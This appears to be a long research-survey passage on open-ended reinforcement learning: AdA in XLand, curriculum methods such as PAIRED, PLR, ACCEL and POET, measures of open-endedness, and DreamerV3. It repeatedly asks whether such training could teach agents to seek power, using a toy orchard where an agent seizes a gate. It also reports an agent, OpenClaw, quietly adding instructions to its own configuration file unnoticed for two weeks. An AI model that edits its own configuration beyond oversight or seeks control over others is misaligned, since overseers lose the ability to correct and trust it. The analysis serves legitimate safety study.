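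During training, an episode consisted of one to six trials at the same task, each lasting 10 to 40 seconds. The world reset after every trial, but the agent kept its memory until the episode ended. Unlike the 2021 agents, AdA also observed its previous reward and how many trials remained.

This arrangement makes exploration worthwhile. An agent that spends its first trial finding out which objects combine may earn no reward in that trial but much more in the next five. Training counts reward across all the trials, so it strengthens this behaviour, just as a long enough episode rewards the orchard agent for walking to the lever. Over many tasks, the network learns a general method for learning new ones, an approach called meta-reinforcement learning. During testing the weights stay fixed, so any improvement between trials must come from what the agent has stored in memory.

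In a test task called Wrong Pair Disappears, AdA had to hold a black cube, but the world started without one. One hidden rule would create the cube from the right pair of objects, and another would destroy objects AdA needed. With only one or two trials, AdA tried different combinations and sometimes hit a dead end. With more trials, it went to the right objects and took shorter routes. When it had eight trials, it did nearly as well in the last one as a version of AdA fine-tuned on the test tasks.

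AdA improved with extra trials on more than 80% of 1,000 held-out tasks, and the largest gain came from going from one trial to two. Improvement stopped after about 13 trials. When Bauer and colleagues trained agents with longer memory on up to 24 trials, the agents kept improving in episodes of over 30 minutes.

### What made adaptation work

AdA used a Transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, as its memory. A Transformer can use information from many earlier time steps at once. An ordinary recurrent network, which compresses the past into a single running summary, failed to adapt in these tasks.

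Task selection mattered as much as it had in 2021. Bauer and colleagues tried an extended version of the earlier filter and a method that prioritizes tasks with high estimated regret, the gap between the agent's score and the best achievable score. Both did far better than drawing tasks at random, and the regret-based method did best when the agent had many trials.

Distillation made larger networks usable. A Transformer with 265 million parameters did worse than one with 23 million when trained from scratch, but clearly better when it spent its first four billion steps learning partly from the smaller network. Distillation also helped when teacher and student were the same size, perhaps because the student avoided bad representations that the teacher had formed early in training.

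With these parts in place, Bauer and colleagues measured what happened as they scaled up the system.

| What they increased | Range | Effect on held-out scores |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer size | 6 million to 265 million parameters | Higher, especially with more trials |
| Memory length | About 600 to 4,200 steps | Higher, even when a shorter memory could already hold the whole episode |
| Number of training tasks | 200 million and 25 billion | Higher, with a bigger gain for the larger model |

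All three changes helped most with the tasks on which agents scored lowest. Simple tasks limited how much a larger model could gain. Bauer and colleagues suggest that environments without a ceiling on complexity, such as those with many agents, may be particularly important for further scaling. Their main single-player run of 100 billion steps took about five weeks, including the teacher's training, and AdA was still improving when the run ended.

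### The comparison with human players

One hundred people played 30 hand-written tasks that AdA had not trained on. They first practised on 23 other tasks to learn the controls and the kinds of rules. Each person then played each test task once, with one to eight trials.

People and AdA both scored higher when they had more trials, and AdA's scores rose at least as steeply as people's. The human players reported lag, which may have lowered their scores, so the rate of improvement is a better comparison than the scores. On a few tasks, only people or only AdA succeeded. People could use one object as a tool to move another, but AdA could not, probably because such situations are extremely rare in XLand. AdA solved some tasks that people failed, likely because these required precise control.

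The comparison shows that a trained agent can work out the rules of a new XLand game in minutes, but not that AdA learned as efficiently as people do. AdA had trained for billions of steps in worlds of the same kind, while the human players had practised on only 23 tasks, although they also had a lifetime of experience with physical objects. One obstacle to strategic awareness is therefore smaller than it looked after hide-and-seek, because an agent that had learned a good method for investigating unfamiliar situations would not have to meet every form of power in training. However, AdA's method covered only the kinds of rule that XLand 2.0 could generate.

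AdA also learned to predict its future rewards, the value of its situation, and its own actions up to four steps ahead, or about half a second. This is closer to the planning Carlsmith describes than anything in the 2021 agents, but half a second is far too short to cover the consequences of gaining control over another player.

### What XLand contains and what it lacks

Both systems are several years old, but they remain useful evidence because their agents were trained without human data. The systems differ considerably in what an agent could learn about other agents.

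| Feature | XLand, 2021 | XLand 2.0, as used for AdA |
|---|---|---|
| Length of play | Two minutes | One to six trials of 10 to 40 seconds in training |
| Players | Two or three | One or two |
| Players' goals | From fully opposed to identical | Always identical |
| Knowledge of goals | Each player sees only its own | Both players receive the same goal |
| Lasting losses | No inescapable places in training | Rules can destroy needed objects until the next trial |
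| What carries over | Nothing between episodes | Memory between trials, but not between episodes |

The 2021 version of XLand contains several simple forms of power. An agent can tag its rival, push it off a hill or take an object the rival needs. As in hide-and-seek, none of this lasts beyond the episode, and players can't talk, bargain or change the rules. An agent can therefore learn that controlling an object briefly is useful, but not how to use control over one thing to gain lasting control over others.

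Hidden goals are the XLand feature most relevant to understanding other agents. In the orchard, everyone wants berries, but an XLand agent doesn't know whether its co-player wants the same sphere, a different one or just to watch. Working this out would often help, but the Make Follow result suggests that agents could do well across the task space without learning to infer their co-players' goals.

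AdA was better equipped to learn about other players but had less reason to, because partners in its two-player tasks always shared a goal and neither gained by hindering the other. Pairs of agents learned to divide the work, for example by passing objects over a wall, and did much better than an agent paired with a partner that moved at random. An experiment in which agents faced the same rival over several trials and remembered what it had done would test more directly whether they learn to model an opponent.

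## How the next training task is chosen

DeepMind chose XLand's training games with a filter based on score thresholds. Other researchers have looked for more general rules.

Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020) named the problem unsupervised environment design in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*. A developer leaves some features of an environment open, such as the positions of the walls and the goal in a maze, and a procedure sets them to suit what the agent can currently do. Each combination of settings is called a level. In the orchard world, the open features might be the position of the lever, the number of rivals and the length of the episode.

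### Regret and the environment designer

The simplest procedure, domain randomisation, fills in the open features at random. Blocks scattered at random almost never form a maze, and the levels don't get harder as the agent improves. Another option is to train a second network to design levels on which the agent scores as low as possible. This network tends to wall off the goal, and the agent learns nothing from an unsolvable level.

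Dennis and colleagues choose levels by regret instead:

$$\text{regret}_\theta(\pi) = U_\theta(\pi^*_\theta) - U_\theta(\pi)$$

Here θ is the level, π is the agent's policy, π* is the best possible policy for that level, and U is the total discounted reward. Regret is zero on a level the agent has mastered, and also on an impossible level, because even the best policy fails there.

Nobody knows the best achievable score on a new level, such as a maze, so PAIRED estimates it with a second agent. It trains three networks together. An environment designer builds the levels, and two agents play them: the protagonist, which is the agent the researchers want to end up with, and the antagonist. Both agents attempt each level several times, and the estimated regret is the antagonist's best score minus the protagonist's average. The designer and the antagonist receive more reward when this gap is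 large, and the protagonist receives more when it is small.

If quick solutions earn more reward than slow ones, the designer does best with the easiest level that the antagonist can solve and the protagonist can't. Once the protagonist learns to solve it, the gap between their rewards closes and the designer has to find a harder level.

The researchers tested the protagonist on mazes that people had drawn. It solved one called Labyrinth in 40% of trials and one called Maze in 18%. An agent that trained against a score-minimising designer solved them in 10% and 0% of trials, and an agent that trained on random levels solved neither.

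Dennis and colleagues also prove that if training settles into an equilibrium, with the designer and antagonist jointly doing as well as they can, the protagonist has the smallest possible worst-case regret. However, training is not guaranteed to settle. In *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design*, Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2021) found that training went wrong in a car-racing game. The designer built simple tracks that happened to suit the antagonist. The protagonist learned to drive in a way that failed even on easy tracks, and on copies of real Formula One circuits it did worse than an agent trained on random tracks.

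### Replaying and editing promising levels

A designer network also learns slowly, because it has to place dozens of blocks before it gets any feedback on the level's quality. Prioritized level replay (PLR) doesn't use a designer network. In *Prioritized Level Replay*, Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel (2020) had a generator produce levels at random and recorded which ones were worth replaying.

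Their score depends on how well the agent predicts its own future reward. On a level it has mastered, the agent expects to succeed and does. On a hopeless level, it expects to fail and does. Its predictions are worst on levels that it solves only some of the time, so PLR ranks levels by the size of the error. The probability of replaying level i is

$$P(i) = (1-\rho)\,P_S(i) + \rho\,P_C(i)$$

where P_S favours levels with high scores, P_C favours levels the agent hasn't played for a long time, and ρ sets the balance between them. PLR needs the second term because old scores become unreliable as the agent changes.

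On 16 video games with generated levels, PLR agents scored on average about 28% higher on held-out levels than agents that sampled their training levels uniformly. Adding a method that alters the images the agent sees raised the gain to 76%.

Jiang, Dennis and colleagues then combined replay with regret by replacing the prediction error with two estimates of regret. One, MaxMC, takes the highest score the agent has achieved on a level and subtracts the score it now expects. The other, positive value loss, averages the amounts by which events turned out better than the agent predicted. They also stopped the agent from learning on new random levels, which it now played only so that the program could score them. In the racing game, the agent learned from half as much experience as under ordinary PLR, yet drove better on the Formula One circuits. In mazes, it needed fewer than 250 million steps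 to outperform a PAIRED agent that had trained for 3 billion.

PLR can only choose from randomly generated levels, and in a large space of levels, few of these will suit a skilled agent. *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (Parker-Holder, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) introduced ACCEL, which makes small edits to levels with high estimated regret. In the maze environment, it starts from an empty room, adds or removes a few blocks, tests the agent on the result and keeps the new level if the agent's estimated regret is high. This works as long as similar levels have similar regret. On held-out mazes of 51 by 51 squares, far larger than any in training, ACCEL's agents succeeded 53% of the time, compared with 25% for PLR's.

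### The learnability score

PAIRED, PLR and ACCEL depend on accurate estimates of regret. In *No Regrets*, Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024) tested the two estimates that PLR and ACCEL use, MaxMC and positive value loss. They took an agent trained with PLR to steer a simulated robot and ran it on 2,500 levels, ranging from ones it never solved to ones it always solved. MaxMC correlated slightly with the agent's success rate, but not with how much the agent could still learn from a level. Positive value loss did a little better but was so noisy that it ranked solved levels alongside useful ones. The researchers suspect that the agent predicts its rewards badly because the robot sees so little of its surroundings.

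As a result, the agents spent much of their time on levels they could already solve. Their average success rate was between 84% and 97% on the levels that PLR and ACCEL had stored for replay.

Rutherford and colleagues propose scoring each level by its learnability, p(1−p), where p is the agent's success rate on that level. If only success earns reward, p measures how often the agent has a success to learn from, and 1−p measures how much it could still improve. The same expression appeared earlier in the formula for chess ratings, where it showed how little an agent learns from opponents it nearly always beats.

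Suppose success earns 1 and failure earns 0:

| Level | Success rate p | Regret | p(1−p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Possible, but the agent has never solved it | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Solved half the time | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Solved nine times in ten | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 |

In the robot experiments, their method tested the agent on 5,000 random levels, trained it on the 100 with the highest learnability, and repeated the test after every 50 updates. The agent's average success rate on the selected levels was 59%. The method outperformed PLR in all four environments. In the single-robot task, an idealised form of regret, which used true success rates and only solvable levels, did about as well. Regret therefore seems to be a sound basis for choosing levels, but it is hard to estimate.

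The learnability score requires a clear success or failure. Many games have one, and so do maths problems with checkable answers, which a language model can practise on. A negotiation often does not. For such tasks, Rutherford and colleagues suggest that the variance of the agent's reward over repeated attempts could replace p(1−p).

Recent papers still use PLR-style replay, including *Imagined Autocurricula* (2025) and *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026). *Imagined Autocurricula* also varies episode length, which in the orchard would determine whether seizing the gate was worthwhile.

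### Tasks that pay only after a long plan

An agent could earn 50 berries in a 200-step episode by sharing the orchard, or 90 by seizing the gate. The true regret of an agent that shares is therefore at least 40. But if it has always shared, its highest score is 50 and its value estimate is about 50, so the MaxMC estimate of regret is close to zero and PLR gives the level low priority for replay. PAIRED's regret estimate would reflect the missed berries only if the antagonist had learned to shut the gate.

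The learnability score has the same weakness. Suppose success means locking the rival out, which takes three steps, and the agent gets each step right by accident 5% of the time. It would succeed about once in 8,000 attempts. A few dozen test runs would almost certainly include no successes, and the score would then be zero. If the agent had already mastered two of the steps on easier levels, its success rate on the whole task would be 5% and the score would be 0.0475, high enough to give the task a chance of being selected.

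Gaining power over people usually takes far more than three steps. A curriculum built on these scores will reach such a task only if a series of easier tasks leads up to it. ACCEL's edits could produce such a series, but ACCEL relies on starting from a simple level. Parker-Holder and colleagues point out that one is not always available. They give the example of hide-and-seek, where a level that is simple for the agents may be complicated to design.

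The environment also has to be able to express the task. Jiang, Dennis and colleagues warn that their methods can't prepare an agent for a setting that the open features don't cover. If the only open features in the orchard are walls and levers, no selection rule will produce a level about persuading a guard.

### Evolving environments and agents together

The easier tasks that prepare a learner for a hard task may not resemble it. Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019) found evidence of this in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, using a simulated two-legged walker on obstacle courses.

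POET maintains up to 20 courses, each with its own agent, and begins with flat ground. When an agent does well on its course, POET makes altered copies of the course, perhaps with wider gaps or taller stumps. It discards any copy on which the agent scores below 50 or above 300, and gives priority to the most novel of the rest. Every agent keeps training on its own course. From time to time POET also tries each agent on the other courses, and if it does better than a course's current agent, a copy of it replaces that agent.

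In one POET run, practice on a harder course improved an agent's performance on an easier one. The agent had learned to shuffle along flat ground in a crouch. POET copied it to a new course with small stumps, where it stumbled until it learned to stand up and jump. POET then moved the upright walker back to the flat ground, where it eventually scored 349. The crouching agent reached only 309 with the same amount of training.

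Wang and colleagues also trained new agents directly on three of the hard courses that POET had solved. A score of 230 counted as success, but the best scores were between 13.6 and 39.6. The agents had learned to stop in front of obstacles because they lost 100 points for falling. A conventional curriculum, which raised the difficulty step by step towards a chosen course, failed on the harder courses as well. When the researchers switched off transfers between courses, POET solved no courses in the most difficult category.

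A series of ever-larger takeovers might therefore be a poor way to teach an agent about power. The agent might learn more from a wide mix of tasks, including some with no obvious connection to control. This is only an analogy, though, since the walker had one body and faced a handful of obstacle types.

Each POET run took about ten days on 256 processor cores and produced a collection of specialists instead of one capable agent. Parker-Holder and colleagues report that ACCEL reached courses of similar difficulty with less than 0.5% of the experience, though its single agent solved only 12% of the test courses in the hardest category. *Enhanced POET* (2020), a follow-up, reports that the original still had difficulty balancing creativity with optimisation.

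### A language model as judge

Any environment rich enough to contain power struggles also contains endless unimportant tasks that an agent could learn. The orchard agent could learn to eat a berry on every fifth step, then on every sixth, and so on. Each of these tasks would have a high learnability score for a while. POET's preference for novelty would not exclude them either, because unimportant tasks can still be new.

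*OMNI* (2023) uses a language model to judge which tasks are interesting, because the model has learned something about what people find interesting from the human writing it was trained on. The aim is to train the agent on tasks that are both learnable and interesting. This worked better than choosing tasks at random or by learning progress alone (how quickly the agent is improving at each task).

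In *OMNI-EPIC* (2024), the language model also writes new environments as computer code, so it isn't limited to the features that a developer made adjustable. It could in principle write an orchard where the agent has to persuade a guard or win an election, if it generated the idea and the simulator could run it.

Human ideas would shape what an agent trained this way experienced, even if it never read human text. A language model is trained on much text about who controls food and why people fight over it, so it would probably rate a task about the gate above one about counting steps. Tasks about power would then be more likely to appear than under a rule such as p(1−p), which ignores what a task is about. Because the judge considers a task's content, developers could also instruct it to leave such tasks out. If it included them, the agent would still need easier tasks first, because it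 learns little from an interesting task that it never completes.

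## Measuring open-endedness, and why open-ended systems level off

A language model that writes and judges its own environments could produce thousands of them in a month. A researcher could not tell from the total whether the process was still open-ended, because later environments might be minor variations on earlier ones. The informal idea of open-endedness, as a process that keeps producing new things to learn from, also leaves unclear what counts as new, and to whom.

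### Novel and learnable

Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, define open-endedness from the point of view of an observer. The observer watches a system's products in order, such as successive versions of an agent, and tries to predict later ones. Let ℓ(t, T) be its error in predicting product T after seeing the first t products, and let E stand for an average over chance. The system is open-ended for this observer if it is both novel and learnable:

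$$\text{novel:}\quad \forall t,\ \forall T>t,\ \exists T'>T:\ \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T')] > \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)]$$

$$\text{learnable:}\quad \forall T,\ \forall t<t'<T:\ \mathbb{E}[\ell(t',T)] < \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)]$$

Novelty means that if the observer stops learning at some point, then for any future product, some later one will surprise it more. Learnability means that if the observer keeps watching, its prediction of any given future product keeps improving.

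A screen of white noise fails the first condition. The observer can learn the dots' average brightness and how much it varies, but after that every frame is as unpredictable as the one before, so the observer's error stops rising. A screen that keeps switching to an arbitrary new kind of noise fails the second condition. The observer does meet new things, but the earlier kinds of noise don't help it predict the next one.

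Learning noughts and crosses is open-ended only until the agent plays perfectly, because later versions do nothing new. An arms race stays open-ended until the agents run out of counter-strategies or start repeating old ones. An observer that has only seen the orchard agents wander about will not predict a race to the lever, but after watching that race it will be less surprised when an agent blocks the path. The definition also excludes endless counting tasks, such as eating a berry on every fifth step, then on every sixth, because an observer that has spotted the rule can predict the rest.

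However, the formula doesn't set a minimum for how much the surprise has to grow. An error that rose from 0.9 to 0.99 to 0.999 and so on would satisfy the novelty condition forever, even though most people would call that a plateau.

### The verdict depends on who is watching

Hughes and colleagues give the example of a system that designs aircraft. A human engineering student finds the designs both novel and learnable, but a mouse can't learn anything from them, and an alien with vast knowledge of aerospace finds nothing new in them.

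The same thing happens with self-play in Go. An oracle that knows the perfect strategy, and judges each version of AlphaZero by how it fares against that strategy, never finds a version novel. An average human player is surprised early in AlphaZero's training, but its later play is too strange for that player to learn from. For a strong professional, the system stays both novel and learnable for longer. The observer's memory matters too. Someone who reads ever harder encyclopaedia articles will eventually forget the early ones, and then the later ones stop making sense.

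Observers also differ in what they try to predict. One researcher might track how well XLand agents climb and throw, while another tracks only who controls what and for how long. The first could see steady novelty in a system that the second thinks has leveled off.

Open-endedness also does not guarantee that a system explores everything. Hughes and colleagues point to simple strategies that amateurs can learn and that beat reimplementations of AlphaZero at Go. Years of self-play had produced a very strong style of play but did not remove these weaknesses.

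Because observers watch for a limited time, Hughes and colleagues also define open-endedness up to a time horizon, which they put at about a month for AdA. AdA was still improving when training ended, but they interpret the results as showing that new abilities had begun to appear more slowly. They think that with ten times the computation, AdA would almost certainly have stopped being open-ended.

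### Evolutionary activity

Researchers in artificial life, who build simulated organisms that evolve, needed a measure of open-endedness long before this. *Measurement of Evolutionary Activity, Teleology, and Life* (Bedau and Packard, 1992) proposed tracking which innovations survive and stay in use. *A Classification of Long-Term Evolutionary Dynamics* (Bedau, Snyder and Packard, 1998) turned the idea into a test.

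The researcher first decides what to count as a component, for example a genotype or a family of species. Each component i has a counter, a_i(t), which goes up by one for every time step in which the component exists. Three statistics follow:

$$D(t) = \#\{i : a_i(t) > 0\} \qquad \bar{A}(t) = \frac{1}{D(t)} \sum_i a_i(t) \qquad A_{new}(t) = \frac{1}{D(t)} \sum_{i:\, a_0 \le a_i(t) \le a_1} a_i(t)$$

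Diversity, D, is the number of components alive at time t. Mean activity is their average age. New activity includes only components that have lasted long enough to look useful but are still fairly young.

Some components survive by luck, so Bedau and colleagues set the lower threshold a₀ by running a "neutral shadow" of the simulation. The shadow copies the timing of every birth and death but picks at random who reproduces and who dies. A component counts as useful once it has lasted longer than it probably would have by chance. Evolution is unbounded if new activity stays positive while total activity (diversity multiplied by mean activity) keeps growing.

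Bedau and colleagues applied the test to Echo, a simulation in which agents fight, trade and mate, and varied its main settings across their whole workable range. At some settings Echo did no better than its shadow. At others it kept producing useful new genotypes, but diversity always levelled off. The fossil record passed the test in both data sets they used, one of 7,111 families and another of 3,358 marine animal families. Recent fossils are more plentiful than old ones, though, which exaggerates the growth in diversity.

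### MODES, worked on a toy series

Dolson, Vostinar and colleagues, in *The MODES Toolbox*, replace the single verdict with four measures, since they regard open-endedness as a matter of degree. They first discard any component that has no descendants after a set number of generations, which is easier than running a shadow. Then they calculate:

- change, the number of surviving components that were absent at the previous checkpoint
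- novelty, the number that have never appeared at any earlier checkpoint
- complexity, the largest number of useful parts in any one component
- ecology, the Shannon entropy of the population, which is higher when there are more components in more equal shares

Suppose the orchard agents use four strategies: wander, which takes 1 rule to carry out; seize the gate, which takes 2; block the path to the lever, which takes 3; and slip through before the gate shuts, which also takes 3. Suppose also that every strategy survives the filter and that the strategies present at a checkpoint have equal shares.

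| Checkpoint | Strategies present | Mean activity | Change | Novelty | Complexity | Ecology |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Wander | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | Wander, seize | 1.5 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | Seize, block | 1.5 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 4 | Block, slip | 1.5 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 5 | Slip, seize | 2.5 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| 6 | Seize, block | 3.5 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 1 |

From checkpoint 5 onward, the agents cycle through old strategies. Novelty drops to zero, but change stays at 1 and so doesn't detect the cycle. Mean activity is more misleading than change because it starts to rise just as the discoveries stop. Old strategies keep adding to their counters each time they return. Dolson and colleagues describe a class of systems with this profile, which the artificial-life literature labels "uncreative".

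MODES also has weaknesses. Dolson and colleagues find the useful parts of a genome by disabling one part at a time and checking whether the organism does worse. A genome with backups can then look simpler than a fragile one, because disabling one copy does no harm. Researchers must also decide what counts as a part, which is much harder for a neural network's policy than for a genome.

Activity statistics can also miss a real arms race. In *Four Steps Toward Open-Ended Evolution*, Maley built a toy model in which hosts and parasites evolve against each other. A successful new defence spreads quickly, but this favours parasites that can defeat it, so it soon disappears. Because the statistics measure a component's usefulness by how long it lasts, the model looks only slightly different from its random shadow. Autocurricula work the same way, so their best strategies may also be short-lived.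 Maley suggests looking for components that spread faster than they would by chance.

### Counting solved environments

*Enhanced POET* introduced ANNECS, the accumulated number of novel environments created and solved. An environment counts if it is neither too hard nor too easy for every agent the run has produced so far, including retired ones, and if some agent later solves it. The first requirement excludes repeats of old challenges, and the second excludes impossible ones.

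The count can never go down, so its slope is what matters. It gives every environment the same weight, whether it requires a slightly longer jump or a completely new way of moving. It also works better for systems that invent environments than for self-play. If researchers counted only the layouts of the hide-and-seek playground, the count would not reflect the six stages of strategy, because the novelty came from the opponents.

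### The plateau in practice

Tierra is a well-known early world of self-copying computer programs that compete for memory and processor time. According to Maley, the first parasites exploited something no earlier program had, but later innovations mostly drove their predecessors extinct, so species kept replacing one another and diversity did not really grow. *An Ecolab Perspective on the Bedau Evolutionary Statistics* reports that Bedau's tests put neither Tierra nor Echo in the same class as the fossil record.

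In Avida, another world of self-copying programs, experimenters can reward organisms with extra processor time for solving specified computational problems. Dolson and colleagues tested MODES in Avida, and they do not present Avida as an exception to the plateau. They write that researchers agree the field is "not particularly close" to building a fully open-ended system.

Geb is the main candidate for an exception. Its agents move, fight and reproduce on a 20 by 20 grid, controlled by evolved neural networks, and selection comes entirely from their interactions with one another. Channon reports in *Unbounded Evolutionary Dynamics in a System of Agents* that Geb was the first autonomous artificial system to pass the test for unbounded evolution. He then looked for faults in the test, mainly in its use of the shadow, and reports that Geb also passed a corrected version. Stout and Spector tried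 to get deliberately unlifelike systems to pass the corrected test and failed, which is some evidence that the test is sound.

Others doubt that passing the test means much. Maley's model, in which parasites compete to match the fixed 32-bit patterns of their hosts, passed the original test, but only on the assumption that trends would continue past the end of the run. He admits that nobody would be satisfied with such a model as an example of open-ended evolution. Dolson and colleagues note that a single component will push mean activity up forever just by surviving. They say Channon's later switch to the median helps a great deal, but the median will also rise without limit if just over half the components stay as they are. These objections don't show that Geb passed for a bad reason, but its world holds at most 400 agents, with at most 20 nodes in each network, and "unbounded" can only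 mean that the statistics were still growing when Channon stopped the run.

POET provides the cleanest measurement of a plateau in machine learning. Over five runs, the original version's ANNECS curve flattened after about 20,000 iterations. Enhanced POET's curve rose almost in a straight line until the experiment ended at 60,000 iterations, though slightly more slowly after 30,000. Each of those runs took about 12 days on 750 processor cores. The researchers expect this curve to flatten too, once there is no new terrain left that a two-legged walker could physically cross.

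### Why growth stops

The original POET seems to have run out of new challenges to generate, since its courses differed only in a few settings, such as the height of stumps and the width of gaps. Enhanced POET generates its terrain with a small neural network that can grow more complex and, in principle, produce a landscape of any shape. It also changed two other things, so comparing the curves alone can't identify the cause of the longer growth, but separate tests on the old courses help. In those tests, judging a course's novelty by whether it changes the ranking of the agents led to the same variety and difficulty as before, but took 82% more computation. A stricter rule for moving agents between courses also matched the earlier results, with 20% less computation. Neither change gave POET a wider range of challenges, so the richer terrain is the most likely explanation for the longer growth.

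A huge number of possible tasks is not enough to keep a system from leveling off. Hughes and colleagues blame AdA's slowdown partly on the limited richness of the tasks in XLand 2.0, most of which differ in ways that call for no new ability. Maley argues that life on Earth must also have some upper limit on diversity, but that it may still be far from that limit because most of the sunlight that reaches the planet goes unused, whereas artificial worlds tend to reach theirs quickly.

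Letting the rules change may push the limit further away. *Formal Definitions of Unbounded Evolution and Innovation Reveal Universal Mechanisms* (2016) compares three ways of varying the rules of cellular automata, which are rows or grids of cells that update one another. It counts evolution as unbounded if the patterns go longer without repeating than an equivalent isolated system would be expected to. Only rules that depended on the system's current state produced open-ended behaviour that scaled. Human societies have rules of this kind, since those in power can rewrite laws, but hide-and-seek and XLand do not.

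A second explanation is that agents face no pressure to change once their strategy is safe. When the hiders lock every box and ramp in time, the seekers have no effective response, so the hiders can keep repeating the same strategy. Experiments on Chromaria, in which coloured creatures must find a matching patch of their world before they can reproduce, support this explanation. Creatures that settle alter the colours around them, so each new type creates openings for others. Dolson and colleagues report that the system no longer sustained change and novelty when the researcher Lisa Soros removed this feedback, the requirement to find a matching patch, or the creatures' ability to choose where to settle.

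Continued rivalry isn't enough, since Echo's agents fought and traded throughout and their diversity still levelled off. Stout and Spector, whom Channon quotes, think that innovation must always remain necessary while earlier innovations stay useful. Tierra mostly failed to meet the second condition, because its newcomers wiped out what came before. In the orchard, control of the gate would have to keep mattering after an agent learned to bargain, or the agent's earlier learning would be wasted.

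Limited computation explains some slowdowns but not all. AdA did better with either a larger network or more training tasks, which suggests that the agent's size and the task space each limited its performance. Enhanced POET slowed after 30,000 iterations because harder courses took longer to learn, and more computation per iteration should have offset that. More computation would not have helped the original POET, which had too few new courses left to find.

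Finally, a measure may seem to level off while it is still growing slowly. Under Bedau and colleagues' definition, a statistic is unbounded only if it grows at least in proportion to time. Diversity that grew with the square root of time would eventually pass every limit, but it would still count as bounded. Slow growth of this sort does occur. Over more than 60,000 generations of a laboratory experiment with 12 populations of *E. coli* bacteria, fitness has followed a curve that never flattens. Dolson and colleagues therefore recommend fitting mathematical models to the data instead of judging by eye whether a line is flat.

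The choice of components can also hide growth. Bedau and colleagues acknowledge that their statistics would not directly register a new kind of component, but they expect a major step, such as the origin of multicellular life, to show up indirectly in counts of cell types. *Evolved Open-Endedness in Cultural Evolution* (2022) adds that the statistics can't distinguish innovations that build on earlier ones from those that don't. That distinction matters here because learning about power would probably have to build up in stages. A faulty measure probably doesn't explain POET's plateau, though, because the same count kept rising when the terrain was richer.

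The evidence is therefore strongest for a shortage of meaningfully different situations, at least in POET. In hide-and-seek, the world offered so few actions that the seekers had no way left to counter the hiders, so that shortage is hard to separate from a lack of pressure. A richer world would ease both problems, but each new skill would take more training to learn.

### Language models as generators and judges

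Language models could relieve the shortage by writing new kinds of environment, as in OMNI-EPIC. Hughes and colleagues argue that a model trained on a fixed dataset is not open-ended by itself, since an observer who had learned the data would find nothing new in its output. They think the model could become part of an open-ended system if it proposed variations and acted as a "proxy observer", steering the search towards things that people would find new and learnable.

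If the same language model picks the tasks and rates their novelty, high ratings may show only that the system has learned to meet that model's criteria. An independent measure would need a different observer, or a count such as ANNECS that depends on what agents can solve.

Recent papers offer few measurements of this kind. In *Position*, Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026) adopt Hughes and colleagues' definition and list systems built on language models for scientific discovery, programming and game worlds. They do not measure novelty or learnability over time for any of these systems, and they say that fully open-ended systems are not yet in wide use. They also cite a report that an agent called OpenClaw set up a nightly job that added instructions to its own configuration file, and that nobody noticed the resulting drift for two weeks. In MODES terms, this drift is change but may not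 be novelty.

Some researchers instead search across many simulations for interesting ones. *Exploring Flow-Lenia Universes with a Curiosity-driven AI Scientist* (2025) does this for a family of cellular automata, but it still describes most artificial evolutionary systems as reaching plateaus in complexity. Such a search can also find a varied collection of simulations without finding one that keeps producing new behavior.

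So far, the case that language models can carry training past the plateau rests more on argument than on measurement. Hughes and colleagues suggest testing this directly by asking people to predict what a system will produce next and checking whether they are still surprised even as their predictions improve. Researchers could run the same test using only predictions about control, such as which agent will end up deciding what the others can do.

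## Learned world models: Dreamer in Minecraft and the Genie worlds

POET could only build courses that its terrain generator could express, and XLand could only create games from its own set of objects and conditions. A learned world model is a neural network trained on recorded experience to predict what follows from an action, so it doesn't need hand-written rules. The experience may come from an agent's own play, a person's play or ordinary video.

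Researchers use these networks in two ways. In the first, called training in imagination, an agent uses a network to predict what will happen and practises on the predictions, as Dreamer does. An orchard agent that had pulled the lever a few times could learn what usually follows, then practise the trip to the lever thousands of times without taking a step in the orchard. In the second, developers use a network to generate a whole world, as with Genie, which a person or another agent explores like a game.

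An agent's own predictor could become the kind of model that Carlsmith's definition requires. A generated world is only an environment, and an agent might do well in it through habit alone.

### How DreamerV3 learns

In *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*, Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2025) tested DreamerV3, the third version of the Dreamer algorithm, on more than 150 tasks with the same settings. DreamerV3 trains three networks together: a world model, a critic that estimates future reward, and an actor, which is the policy. Training repeats five steps.

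1. The agent plays and stores what it observes, does and earns.
2. An encoder compresses each observation into a short code.
3. A recurrent network keeps a running memory of past codes and actions. From this memory the world model predicts the next code, and from the two together it predicts the reward and whether the episode continues.
4. Starting from a stored moment, the actor chooses an action, the world model predicts the result, and the actor chooses again. The game itself plays no part in this step.
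5. The critic learns to estimate the total reward of these imagined sequences, and the actor becomes more likely to choose actions that turned out better than the critic expected.

The world model learns by reducing a sum of three errors:

$$L = L_{pred} + L_{dyn} + 0.1\,L_{rep}$$

The first, L_pred, is small when the model can rebuild the observation from its code and correctly predict the reward and the end of the episode. L_dyn trains the predicted code to match the one the encoder produces, and L_rep pushes the encoder towards codes that are easier to predict. If every observation had the same code, the model could predict it perfectly, but the code would carry no information about the observation. DreamerV3 guards against this by ignoring L_dyn and L_rep once they are small enough.

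Each imagined sequence is 16 steps long. In simplified form, the actor tries to raise

$$R_1 = r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \dots + \gamma^{14} r_{15} + \gamma^{15} v_{16}$$

where each r is a predicted reward, v is the critic's estimate of everything after the sequence ends, and γ is 0.997. Minecraft runs at 20 steps per second, so the agent imagines 0.8 seconds of play at a time. Later consequences affect the actor only through the critic's estimate, and the discount shrinks them quickly. A reward one minute away counts for less than 3% of its value, and one 20 minutes away for practically nothing.

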